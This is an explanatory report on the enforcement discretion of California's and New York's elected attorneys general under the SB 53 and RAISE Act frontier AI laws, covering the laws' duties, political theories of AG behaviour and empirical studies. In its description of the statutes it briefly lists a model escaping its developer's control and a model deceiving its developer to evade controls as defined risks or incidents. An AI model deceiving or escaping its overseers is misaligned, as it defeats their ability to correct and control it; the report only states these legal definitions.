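# Political discretion of elected attorneys general in enforcing frontier AI safety laws

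## The two laws, the two offices and what they leave to choice

An attorney general (AG) is the chief legal officer of a US state. The AG defends the state in court, advises its agencies and, on the public's behalf, sues companies that break its laws. In California, New York and most other states, voters elect the AG, so the person who decides whether to sue a company is also a politician who belongs to a party, raises campaign money and may want higher office. The US Attorney General is a separate, federal officer whom the president appoints.

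Two states now rely on their attorneys general to police the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws let the attorney general sue a developer, but neither requires it. Lawyers call this enforcement discretion, the freedom to choose which violations to investigate, sue over, settle or ignore.

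### What the developers must do

Both laws use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

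The laws match because New York copied California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, having already agreed with the legislature to change it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and much of its wording. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation now carries at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

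The central duty is the same in SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and the amended New York text (the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, lowers the risk, uses outside testers, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It must also cover models used only internally. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack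 or a serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

Under both laws, the company writes the framework and must follow it, but neither law sets a level of safety that a model has to reach. An AG who sues over a failure to follow the framework has to compare the company's conduct with that document, which leaves little basis for suing a company that promised little, in loose terms.

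The other duties concern information. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though both laws excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Every three months, or on another schedule they arrange, large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models.

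Finally, developers must report any "critical safety incident", which is defined more narrowly than it sounds. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. On the natural reading, a developer whose model weights were stolen would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless it led to death or injury.

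| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Highest penalty the AG can seek | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
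| Penalties an agency can levy itself | None | $1,000 a day plus unpaid fees, for lapses over disclosure statements and fees |
| Private suits over these duties | None; employees can sue over retaliation | None |
| First annual summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

Both states require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

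The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. For a developer just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developer it is a far smaller share. The total would depend heavily on how a court counts violations, which neither penalty clause specifies. Both clauses provide only for monetary penalties, so an AG who wanted a judge to halt a release or order a change in testing would need authority from another law.

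Developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But an AG cannot seek penalties against them under either state's new law, because the penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers. The law firm Davis Polk points out this gap in New York for false statements, and the wording of California's law creates the same gap.

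### Who can enforce what

In California, the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, collects the reports. Under SB 53, the penalty is recoverable "in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General", and the wording is the same in Counsel Stack's copy of the 2026 code, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). SB 53 also overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a city that found the AG too passive could not adopt such a rule itself.

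Two law firms and an insurance publisher have misdescribed how New York divides enforcement between the AG and the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) credits the department with "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority". It mentions the million-dollar penalties without naming the AG, and describes them as "starting at" $1 million, when that is the maximum for a first violation. Morrison Foerster also says the department's new office oversees enforcement, though it correctly assigns the large penalties to the AG. The insurance publisher IRMI makes the opposite mistake, naming only the AG as an enforcer and omitting the department's power to fine. Davis Polk describes the division correctly.

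Section 1427 provides that the AG "may bring a civil action" when a large frontier developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. These are the duties that bear on safety, and no other official can seek the penalties for breaking them. Section 1428 gives the department's office a much narrower power. Each large developer must file a disclosure statement that lists its names, addresses, owners and contacts, and must pay a share of the cost of running the office. If a developer fails to file, files false information or does not pay, the office can, after notice and a hearing, fine it $1,000 a day and collect what it owes. The office cannot use this power to fine a developer for ignoring its safety framework.

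One overlap remains. Wiley Rein reads the act as also letting the AG sue over a missing disclosure statement. That is plausible, since section 1427 covers any document the act requires a company to transmit, and under section 1428 the daily fine is in addition to other penalties. Unlike its California counterpart, the office can also write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements. These could add to the duties a company might breach, but the AG would still decide whether to sue for the large penalties.

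The agencies' information matters more than their power to fine. In both states, incident reports go to the agency rather than the AG. New York's office "shall consider" passing them to the AG "as appropriate", so it must consider a referral but need not make one. California's Office of Emergency Services may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but no clause requires it to alert the AG. Both agencies answer to the governor, so an AG may never see a report that would have justified a case. SB 53 gives California's AG a second source of information by protecting employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report concerns directly to the AG. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

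### Why nobody can make an attorney general sue

Both legislatures imposed duties and deadlines where they chose to. Developers have 15 days or 72 hours, depending on the law, to report an incident, and 30 days to publish a changed framework. The agencies must review developers' incident reports and produce annual summaries. SB 53 also requires a large developer to give an employee who raises a concern internally a monthly update on its investigation, but it does not entitle an employee who goes to the AG to any answer. The AG's one fixed task is to produce an annual report, from January 2027, with anonymized information about the employee reports that the office has reviewed.

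Neither law requires the attorney general to sue. Under New York's law, the attorney general "may" sue. California's wording is a little stronger and could be read as a command, since a developer that violates the law "shall be subject to" a penalty. But "shall" applies to the developer, and the next sentence only establishes who can collect the penalty.

A better argument for a duty comes from the California constitution, which charges the AG with seeing that state laws are "uniformly and adequately enforced". But that sentence is hard to turn into a court order. A person who wants a judge to make an official act can seek a writ of mandate in California or bring an Article 78 proceeding in New York. Both procedures work when the law imposes a definite duty, such as issuing a license to someone who meets every condition for it. They do not ordinarily let a judge make a discretionary choice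 in the official's place, and the decision whether to sue a particular company is highly discretionary.

The US Supreme Court gave the classic reasons for leaving enforcement decisions to agencies in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners on death row had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, and the agency declined. The Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such a refusal. An agency has to weigh whether a violation took place, whether it would win and whether the money would do more good elsewhere, and courts are badly placed to judge these questions. The ruling concerns federal agencies and does not bind state courts on state law, but its reasoning applies easily to an AG with a limited staff and many statutes to enforce. The Court also left room for legislatures to limit an agency's discretion by writing guidelines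 into the law, which the California and New York legislatures did not do here.

Private parties cannot enforce either law's safety requirements. The RAISE Act expressly does not create a private right to sue over violations, and only the AG can seek SB 53's penalty. California makes an exception for employees who face retaliation, so an engineer fired for reporting a safety violation can sue over the firing, but the AG still decides whether to pursue the violation.

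### The choices open to an attorney general

If a tip or an incident report reaches the AG, the easiest response is to do nothing, which under these laws requires no explanation and creates no public record. The AG can also write to the company for information, and can publish the letter if public pressure seems useful.

A subpoena goes further, since general statutes in both states let the AG demand documents and testimony before filing suit. The new laws make subpoenas more useful. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes but must keep the full version for five years, so the evidence should still exist when investigators ask for it.

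If the evidence is good, the AG can negotiate a settlement. The company may agree to pay money, and it can also promise things that the AG could not have obtained under the penalty clauses, such as outside audits or a change in how it tests its models. In return, the company avoids a trial and, often, an admission of fault.

The AG's remaining option is to sue. The AG can sue under SB 53 or the RAISE Act and ask for the penalties described above, or use older law, because both new laws leave existing duties and remedies in place. In California, the AG can use the unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, or sue for public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers the public. New York recently strengthened its general consumer law. Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices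 Act* explains that the AG, who could already sue over deceptive practices, can now also sue over "unfair" and "abusive" ones.

A cautious litigator has reasons to use the older laws. Judges have interpreted them for decades, and they allow court orders as well as money. They also do not single out AI, which may matter now that a December 2025 executive order has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. California relied on older, general laws when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. An AG can be active against AI companies without using the new safety law, so a count of cases under SB 53 alone would miss that activity.

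### The two office-holders

These choices belong to two Democrats, Rob Bonta in California and Letitia James in New York. Voters re-elected both on 3 November 2026.

Bonta won 65.5% of the vote to 34.5% for Michael Gates, a Republican and former city attorney of Huntington Beach. The margin was 31 points, up from 18 in 2022. These figures could still change slightly, since the state has until 11 December to certify the count, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026). Bonta was appointed in April 2021, when Xavier Becerra left the office to join President Biden's cabinet, and won a full term in 2022. The new term runs until January 2031. It will be Bonta's last as AG, because California's constitution allows two terms and does not count a partial term as short as the one Bonta inherited. Bonta could still run for another office, as Becerra did in winning the governorship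 in the same election.

James beat the Republican Saritha Komatireddy, a former federal prosecutor, by 60.2% to 39.8%, a margin of 20 points, up from 9 in 2022. WAMC's *New York Attorney General James wins reelection to third term* (2026) notes that James first won the office in 2018. The third term lasts until the end of 2030, and James may run again because New York sets no limit on an AG's terms. James also entered the race for governor in 2021 but withdrew that December.

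Neither of them, then, has to face voters again before 2030, and the RAISE Act's first four years fall entirely within James's new term. The results are weak evidence of a mandate on AI. In Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026), Bonta's most prominent pledge is to counter the Trump administration, which he had by then sued more than 50 times, according to his campaign website. Gates had promised support for local governments and more money for local police. The article does not mention AI in its account of either platform.

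An AG who files no cases under SB 53 complies with it as fully as one who files ten. The two laws give no basis for predicting how often Bonta or James will sue. Outsiders will also have trouble telling how either AG uses this discretion, because incident reports are exempt from public-records requests in both states. A year without a lawsuit could mean that no company broke the law, that a private warning was enough, that a report never left the agency that received it, or that the AG read the report and decided not to pursue the company.

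## Theories of why elected attorneys general sue or hold back

Neither law tells an AG when to sue, so any forecast has to start from what AGs want and what constrains them. Legal scholars and political scientists offer five main explanations for AGs' choices: career ambition, voters, interest groups, the habits of the office, and conflict with the federal government. They developed most of these explanations while debating tobacco, antitrust, and drug company cases, so applying them to frontier AI takes some guesswork.

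### Career ambition

One theory is that attorneys general (AGs) who want higher office look for cases that earn them public credit and avoid slow, obscure or risky ones. In *Lure of Direct Impact Draws Members of Congress into Attorney General Roles*, the National Association of Attorneys General repeats a joke based on this theory, that "AG" stands for "aspiring governor". Marshall (2006) adds in *Break Up the Presidency?* that an AG and a governor who agree on an issue may still compete to look tougher on it, even if they belong to the same party.

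Big cases may also lead AGs to seek higher office, including some who were content in their jobs. *When is AG Short for Aspiring Governor?* (Provost, 2010) examines why some AGs run for higher office and others do not, and treats taking part in multistate actions (cases that several AGs run together against one company) as a possible cause.

Ambition for higher office is common among elected AGs. Klein (2025), in *Does Method Matter?*, traced the careers of AGs who served between 1970 and 2020. Of the 271 who first reached the office by election, 62.4% sought high political office and 48.3% ran for governor. Of the 153 first appointed to the office, 17.0% sought high office and 9.2% ran for governor. Devins and Prakash (2015), in *Fifty States, Fifty Attorneys General, and Fifty Approaches to the Duty to Defend*, found that about 21.5% of all AGs ran for governor, compared with 34% across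 Klein's two groups, so the estimate depends heavily on the period and the method. The share seeking higher office also varies by state. In Klein's data, it was seven of nine AGs in California, four of nine in New York and one of nine in Wisconsin.

For frontier AI, the theory predicts that an AG will sue a well-known company soon after an event in the news and early enough to help in the next campaign. It also predicts that AGs will have little interest in whether a company's risk assessment followed the details of its own framework. But some politicians now want the AG's job for its own sake. Members of Congress have left Washington to run for it, and *They're a path to becoming governor* (Associated Press, 2024) describes the same change. An AG who plans to stay may care more about building a long record than getting quick publicity.

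### Elected and appointed attorneys general

Voters elect the AG in 43 states. The governor appoints the AG in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, the legislature does so in Maine, and the state supreme court does so in Tennessee.

Klein's figures do not show that elections make AGs ambitious, because ambitious lawyers may prefer states where they can run for the post, and governors may avoid appointing future rivals. Klein also classifies AGs by how they first took office, so an AG with Bonta's history, appointed to a vacancy and elected later, would count as an appointee. The data cover only candidacies, so they do not show whether elected AGs sue more companies.

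Who controls the lawsuit probably matters more here than ambition. The agencies that receive incident reports already answer to the governor. If the governor also appointed the attorney general, one politician would influence both the information and the lawsuit, and could quietly discourage a case to keep AI companies in the state. Electing the attorney general separately makes that harder, but it also gives the governor's agencies a reason to withhold reports from a political rival.

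The contrast between elected and appointed attorneys general (AGs) is less sharp in practice than on paper. Klein points out that Alabama's supreme court has ranked the governor above the elected AG in controlling the state's litigation. Marshall writes that governors in Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Jersey appoint their AGs but cannot remove them at will.

### Voters and interest groups

A simpler theory is that AGs do what their state's voters want. Lemos and Young (2018), in *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization*, explain that an AG in a close state has to win over voters in the middle, while one in a safe state can concentrate on the party's own supporters. Their example is Massachusetts, where Democrats hold the office securely. Maura Healey, then the AG, brought roughly fifteen suits against the Trump administration in 2017, even though the state's Republican governor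 had a 71% approval rating.

Bonta and James won by wide enough margins to be in a similar position. The theory predicts that they will act against AI companies if Democratic voters want it, and that Republican objections will have little effect. It is less useful for predicting individual cases, because few voters follow the office closely. In all ten states that elected an AG in 2024, fewer people voted in that race than for president (Horton 2025, *The Use and Misuse of Consumer Protection Enforcement Authority*).

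Donors and industries watch attorneys general closely. The Republican Attorneys General Association raised $470,000 in 2002 and $16 million in 2014, according to Lemos and Young. The association and its Democratic counterpart together spent about $10 million on a single race in 2017. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, worried in 2001 that companies would persuade their home state's attorney general to sue competitors. In *The New Front in the Clean Air Wars* (2017), Savit raises a related concern about the influence of fossil-fuel companies.

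An AG who helps a local industry may also be doing what voters want. In the online magazine Law & Liberty, *Shocked, Shocked that Federalism is Occurring Here* defends Republican AGs who filed lawsuits alongside energy companies and appeared with them at press conferences. It argues that the industry supports middle-class incomes in energy-producing states, so it makes sense for their AGs to protect it. Critics may still see this behavior as industry capture rather than representation, and the lawsuits alone are not enough to tell which it is.

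In California, interest groups could push the AG toward suing or holding back. Several leading AI developers have their headquarters there and can lobby for leniency, but they also compete with one another, and one might welcome a case against a rival. Unions, parents' groups and AI safety organizations can also press for action. The theory most clearly predicts that the AG will target a company with few political allies in the state.

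### Shared cases and suits against Washington

Much of an AG's caseload may depend little on who the AG is. Career lawyers stay when an AG leaves office, and they tend to bring the kinds of cases they know. They also share work with other states, so joining some cases takes very few resources.

*Commandeering Federalism* (Nolette 2016) explains why AGs rarely refuse to join a settlement. Once a company agrees to terms, those terms bind it regardless of how many states sign. An AG who stays out gives up the state's share of the money without changing the company's obligations. The company also wants every state to sign, because that ends all the claims at once. William Pryor of Alabama criticized the tobacco suits but still signed the $206 billion settlement of 1998. Scott Pruitt of Oklahoma was a rare holdout from the $25 billion mortgage settlement of 2012.

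SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't suit this way of working. Staff have no past cases to copy, and only California's AG can seek SB 53's penalty, so AGs in other states can't join in seeking it. The theory therefore predicts that AGs will bring a joint consumer-protection case and either leave out the new safety law or add it as an extra claim.

Suing the federal government also takes up lawyers' time. Nolette finds that AGs of both parties join suits against companies but divide by party when they sue the federal government. In The Economist's *State attorneys-general are shaping national policy* (2024), Nolette says that Democratic AGs sued the federal government more often in four years than in the previous sixteen.

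The conflict with the Trump administration seems to leave Democratic attorneys general fewer lawyers for cases against AI companies, though this is an inference. The conflict could also encourage such cases, because the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws made AI part of it. A Democratic AG could present a case under SB 53 as a defense of the state's right to make its own laws. Whether the conflict leads to more AI cases or fewer depends partly on how many lawyers the office can spare.

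### Why an injury attracts more cases than a missing document

Political salience is the degree to which the public notices an issue and judges officials by it. It matters most to the theories about ambition and voters, since an AG gets no credit for a case nobody hears about. Publicity can also strengthen an AG's bargaining position, according to Lemos and Young, who observe that an AG's press conference gets more attention than a private lawyer's statement.

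Suppose a developer in California reports a critical safety incident on day 20 instead of day 15. The delay itself hurts nobody, so the AG has no victim to present to the public. The AG would have to explain what a frontier model is, what the law requires and why five days matter, all for a modest penalty. Because the report is confidential, voters are unlikely to find out if the AG ignores the delay. A missing safety framework is easier to spot, since the company should have published it, but it has no identifiable victim either.

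A visible injury is far easier to explain than a paperwork violation. Nolette notes that Democratic AGs present settlements with companies as justice for cheated consumers, while Republicans present them as law and order or as the recovery of taxpayers' money. These descriptions work much better when someone has lost something. If salience drives enforcement, AGs should therefore bring fewer cases over documents and deadlines than over injuries. They might still bring some, because paperwork violations are often easy to prove and an AG might want a quick win or to be the first to use the law.

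A dramatic incident could make it politically risky for an AG not to sue. If an AI system carried out a cyberattack that shut down a hospital, reporters would ask what the developer had known and what the AG had done about it. A risk assessment that the company had skipped months earlier would become part of the explanation for the harm.

After an incident, an attorney general might sue the company in the news but not contact a competitor missing the same document. Once people had been hurt, the attorney general could also more easily use consumer-protection or public nuisance law. The resulting case might barely rely on the safety law, even if the incident had made that law seem urgent.

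### Does politics corrupt enforcement or make it accountable?

Few people in this debate deny that politics affects AGs' decisions. Nolette objects that AGs use the threat of lawsuits, often based on untested legal theories, to privately negotiate national rules that no legislature passed. A reply in Law & Liberty argued that some problems need a national answer and that occasional national settlements do not show that AGs are "ruining" federalism. In a rejoinder, *State Attorneys General Remain Unsteady Allies for Federalism*, Nolette agreed that AGs were not the main culprits but still considered them unreliable defenders of state autonomy.

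Nolette's objection is weak against a suit under SB 53, because California's legislature wrote the duties the AG would enforce. It is stronger against a public nuisance case that ends with a company accepting new rules for testing its models.

The legal scholar Michael Greve, whose *Cartel Federalism?* (2005) examines antitrust enforcement by AGs, compares cooperating states to a cartel. As Nolette summarizes the argument, states should compete for residents and investment, partly by regulating less, but they can instead collude to raise regulation everywhere. Lemos and Young reply that states sometimes face problems they cannot solve separately, which leaves those that want regulation little choice but to seek a national solution. Frontier AI looks like such a problem, since people in every state can use a model developed in California. But for the same reason, California's AG could set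 terms for millions of people who cannot vote there.

Posner wanted to bar states from bringing antitrust suits except where a private party could sue, as Proger recounts in a statement on antitrust and federalism. Conrad (2020), in *In Defense of State Enforcement*, replies that states add more than 150 antitrust lawyers to the country's enforcement capacity. If Posner's proposal were applied to frontier AI, nobody could seek the penalties in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since private parties cannot sue for them. Posner also worried that companies would use an AG against their competitors, and that concern still applies to frontier AI.

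The lack of other enforcers also changes Lemos and Young's main defense of AGs. They argue that if AGs stopped suing, class-action lawyers and advocacy groups, whom voters cannot remove, would bring many of the same cases. If AGs stopped enforcing the new AI laws, no one else could enforce them.

Horton accuses AGs of using consumer-protection law to advance their careers and parties. She cites Bonta's suit against Exxon Mobil and Texas Republican AG Ken Paxton's action against Annunciation House, a migrant shelter. She proposes that bar associations discipline AGs who misuse their powers. Marshall admits that politics affects AGs' decisions but sees an advantage in electing them separately from the governor, because voters can then judge the state's legal decisions apart from the governor's record.

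Marshall's argument works better for lawsuits than for inaction, because voters can judge a case that the AG files but not a confidential incident report that the AG reads and puts aside. Bonta also cannot run for AG again, so California's voters can reward or punish his record only if he seeks another office. His accountability to them therefore depends on the ambition that Horton distrusts.

Judges and legislators may react sooner. In the Associated Press article, James Tierney, a former Maine AG, warns that AGs who behave like members of Congress will lose the deference courts usually give them. Legislators can cut an AG's budget, which Lemos and Young say happened in North Carolina.

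### What each theory predicts

These theories provide predictions but no measurements, and one case can fit several of them. California's suit against OpenAI in November 2026 named a famous company and relied on older, general laws, as both the ambition theory and the staff-habits theory would predict. The table shows where the theories' predictions differ.

| Theory | Timing | Target | Choice of law |
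|---|---|---|---|
| Career ambition | Soon after a widely reported incident, or ahead of a campaign | A household name | Whichever law offers the bigger headline and remedy |
| Voter representation | When the majority party's voters are worried about AI | A company those voters distrust | Either, since few voters notice the statute |
| Interest groups | When donors, unions or rival companies press for a case | A company with few allies in the state | A narrow claim that does not threaten friendly companies |
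| Staff and shared cases | When other states are ready to join | A company already under investigation elsewhere | Consumer-protection law |
| Partisan conflict | Later if federal suits absorb the staff, sooner if Washington attacks the state's AI law | A company close to the federal administration | SB 53 or the RAISE Act, to defend the state's authority |

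## Statistical studies of politics in state enforcement

Political scientists and economists have tested parts of these theories on several decades of state lawsuits. Nobody has yet tested them on an AI safety law, so the evidence comes mainly from antitrust and consumer-protection cases. Some studies cover AGs directly, while others cover federal agencies or state regulators who work for governors and apply to AGs only by analogy.

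### What the case databases leave out

Most of this research relies on lists of cases that AGs filed or settled. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) publishes one, the *Multistate Settlements Database*, which begins in the early 1980s. For each agreement between a company and a group of AGs, it gives the states that led, the states that joined, the settlement amount and the terms. Nolette helped NAAG create it in 2021 and also maintains a separate database, which Open Casebook's *Multistate Advocacy* (2022) recommends as the best resource for tracking multistate cases.

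NAAG's *Multistate Data Collection Methods* explains that its database covers cases that involve at least two AGs and end in a settlement or something similar. The database generally leaves out suits by a single state and informal investigations that ended without a formal resolution. If Bonta alone sued a developer under SB 53, the case would not normally appear.

Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that tracks corporate misconduct, maintains a broader database called Violation Tracker. In 2019 it contained more than 7,000 actions by state AGs, 644 of which involved several states. More than 80% of those 644 cases targeted large corporations. At least 40 states took part in 172 of the 644, which required AGs from both parties. Good Jobs First also found that New York and California took the lead most often, so the two offices that enforce the frontier AI laws have more experience than most in bringing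 cases against large companies.

None of these databases lists the violations that AGs knew about and ignored. If Republican AGs settle fewer cases than Democratic ones, they may be more lenient, but companies in their states may also break the law less often or stop after a private warning. A count of cases cannot separate these explanations, and nearly all the studies of AGs share this weakness.

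### Liberal voters and large settlements

Colin Provost, a political scientist at University College London, has done much of the research on why some states join multistate cases. Provost (2003) examined seven prominent cases from 1996 to 1998. The ideology of a state's citizens and the institutional structure of its attorney general's office best predicted whether the state joined.

*The Politics of Consumer Protection* (Provost 2006) covers every multistate consumer-protection settlement between 1989 and 1998. It uses one regression, pooling all the years, to relate how often each state took part to the state's political and economic features. States with more liberal voters took part more often, and social and economic conditions also helped explain the differences.

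The regression does not show why liberal states join more. Their voters may reward an AG for suing companies, or they may elect AGs who would sue anyway. An AG who wants voters' approval might bring more cases if the public grew more worried about AI, while an AG who acts from conviction might not.

The study also measures the decision to join a case, which takes fairly little effort. One state or a small group usually does most of the early investigative work, as Provost explains, so a state can have a high participation rate without ever having started a case.

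Provost (2010), in *An Integrated Model of U.S. State Attorney General Behavior in Multi-State Litigation*, analyzed each state's decision whether to join each of 172 lawsuits that AGs filed and settled between 1989 and 2002. Using individual decisions instead of yearly rates makes it possible to test whether features of the case matter as well as features of the state. AGs were more likely to join when the violation was severe, when the settlement was larger and when consumer interests were strong in their state.

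A separate study of AGs' careers supports part of the ambition theory. Provost found that AGs active in multistate lawsuits were also likely to run for higher office. These AGs may have used the lawsuits to prepare for a campaign, but an energetic AG might join lawsuits and seek higher office for unrelated reasons.

The prospect of a large settlement can also outweigh ideology. *Antitrust Law and Distributive Politics in the American States* (Provost 2014) found that AGs from liberal states were more willing to bring antitrust cases than those from conservative states, but the gap was smaller when defendants were richer. AGs from conservative states were reluctant to forgo a share of a large settlement. Provost also expected AGs to prefer clear violations, such as price-fixing, to merger cases, where the companies may not have done anything wrong yet.

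Provost had found nearly the opposite pattern in consumer-protection cases, where AGs followed their voters' ideology only when the defendants were large and wealthy. Provost argues that conservative AGs put their principles aside in antitrust cases against rich companies because those cases are very likely to pay. That may be right, but the defendant's wealth still strengthened the influence of ideology in consumer protection and weakened it in antitrust. Nobody can say in advance which pattern a frontier AI case would follow.

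*An Examination of Multistate Antitrust Enforcement by U.S. State Attorneys General* (Dove and Dove, 2014) attributes the growth of multistate antitrust cases mainly to voters' preferences, special interests, and legal changes that made such cases cheaper over time.

### Party and election years in antitrust cases

The clearest estimate of the effect of party comes from two economists' regressions on antitrust cases that states filed between 1990 and 2019. The regressions cover all 50 states and the District of Columbia. They count only cases in which a state was a lead or co-lead plaintiff, which takes more commitment than signing a settlement. They compare each state with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between states.

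Republican AGs filed about 20% fewer antitrust cases a year than Democrats, which is a small difference in absolute terms. The average state led 0.9 cases a year from 2005 to 2019, so a 20% reduction is about one fewer case every five or six years. In more than 60% of the state-years in the data, the state led none. Party predicted how many cases an AG filed better than it predicted whether the AG filed any in a given year.

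Neither California nor New York has had a Republican AG since the 1990s, so most of the evidence on party differences comes from other states. The data also omit settlements that AGs reached before filing suit. If Republicans prefer to settle early, the true difference in enforcement is smaller than 20%.

The same regressions include measures of local industry. When the share of a state's private-sector workers employed by firms with more than 500 workers rose by one percentage point, the state filed about 6% fewer antitrust cases. Large employers may be better at avoiding enforcement. A one-point rise in union membership had a similar effect, perhaps because unions and employers share an interest in protecting jobs. But more unionized states filed more cases in which they were the only plaintiff, so the pattern does not show a general reluctance to sue.

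An earlier version of the research, which covered 1992 to 2006, found that appointed AGs filed fewer antitrust cases than elected ones. The longer study could not properly test this, because only the District of Columbia switched from an appointed to an elected AG during the period it covered. The evidence that elections make AGs more active therefore rests on comparisons between states that differ in other ways.

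*Antitrust enforcement by state attorneys general* (Dove 2014) appears to be the only study that directly tests how AGs' own elections affect the timing of their cases. Dove analyzed state antitrust actions between 1990 and 2008 and found that enforcement rose and fell with the electoral cycle, more strongly under some state institutions than others. The increase appeared only when a state joined a multistate case, and elections had no clear effect on cases that a state led or brought alone.

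This fits the idea that AGs look for easy publicity near an election. Joining a case lets an AG announce a lawsuit while other states do most of the work, whereas leading one takes years and could go wrong before the vote. But Dove's data end in 2008 and cover only antitrust. There seems to be no comparable test for consumer-protection cases or cases against technology companies.

### Donations and narrow election wins

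In September 2013, Florida's attorney general, Pam Bondi, said her office was considering joining New York's lawsuit against Trump University. Four days later, her political committee received $25,000 from Donald Trump's foundation. About a month after the announcement, her office decided not to act. Wiedemann (2022), in *The Firm-Level Effects of Political Connections to State Attorneys General*, recounts the episode and notes that nobody established that the donation bought the decision.

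One case cannot show whether donations protect companies. Neither can comparing donors with other companies, because a company that expects an investigation has more reason to donate. Donors might then be investigated as often as other companies even if donating made an investigation less likely.

Wiedemann got around this problem with regression discontinuity, a method that uses a cutoff to divide similar cases into two groups almost by chance. In an election, the cutoff is the line between losing and winning.

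Suppose two companies each donated to a candidate for AG, and one company's candidate won with 50.5% of the vote while the other's lost with 49.5%. Both companies chose to donate, and neither could have predicted such a close result, so they are probably alike in most ways except that one now has a connection to the AG. If companies that backed narrow winners later face fewer investigations than companies that backed narrow losers, the connection is a likely reason. To estimate the effect, the researcher fits a line to the investigation data on each side of the 50% cutoff and measures the jump between the two lines at the cutoff.

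Wiedemann's data cover publicly traded companies that donated to candidates for AG between 1990 and 2018. The data include 230 elections, but only 33 had a margin under 5 percentage points. The study leaves out companies that gave to both the winner and the loser. Of the 662 companies that donated in the 33 closest races, 53 faced an AG investigation in the next four years.

Across all the elections studied, donating to the winner had no detectable relationship with investigations. In close elections, companies that had donated to the winner faced fewer investigations, but the size of the difference depended on which other variables the model included.

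| Factors the model adjusts for | Change in chance of investigation | Companies | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.9 points | 1,653 | No |
| Year | −6.1 points | 592 | Yes |
| Industry | −3.2 points | 1,381 | No |
| Company size and market value | −4.2 points | 1,212 | No |
| Year and industry | −6.2 points | 807 | Yes |
| Year, industry, company size and market value | −6.8 points | 822 | Yes |

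Wiedemann prefers the estimate of 6.8 percentage points because that model should be the most precise. Companies that had narrowly missed a connection faced an 8 to 9% chance of investigation, so a connection would remove about four-fifths of the risk. That would be a remarkably large effect for a donation, especially as most states limit how much a company can give, so it is more likely that the true effect is smaller or that chance produced part of the estimate.

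The number of companies also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Companies that backed the same candidate won or lost together, so the 662 companies represent only 33 election results. Wiedemann checked for this by treating each of the 22 closest elections as a single observation, and the effect on investigations disappeared. Wiedemann calls the evidence on investigations "suggestive", which is fair.

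The results on fines are much weaker. Wiedemann reports that connected companies paid fines two to three times lower than others, but each estimate rests on between 19 and 34 companies. The models use the logarithm of the fine, and most of the coefficients lie between about −2 and −3, which, taken literally, would mean that connections cut fines by more than 80%. In one model the coefficient is −19, which would reduce almost any fine to almost nothing. The companies that gained a connection had also paid higher fines before the election, so the two groups already differed.

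Wiedemann found no significant difference between Republican and Democratic AGs, which is weak evidence against the idea that AGs were simply sparing companies that shared their politics. However, the study does not count money that companies give through the Republican and Democratic AG associations, so some companies it treats as unconnected may have been connected.

The study's results also may not apply to California and New York, because a regression discontinuity estimates the effect of a donation in a very close race, and Bonta and James both won easily. An AG in a safe seat may need donors less, or may face less scrutiny for helping them, and the results can't be used to distinguish between these possibilities.

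### Indirect evidence from other enforcers

Studies of other enforcers often have more data, but none measures what AGs do. They are useful mainly for showing how political pressure can affect the choice of target, the timing of a case and the penalty.

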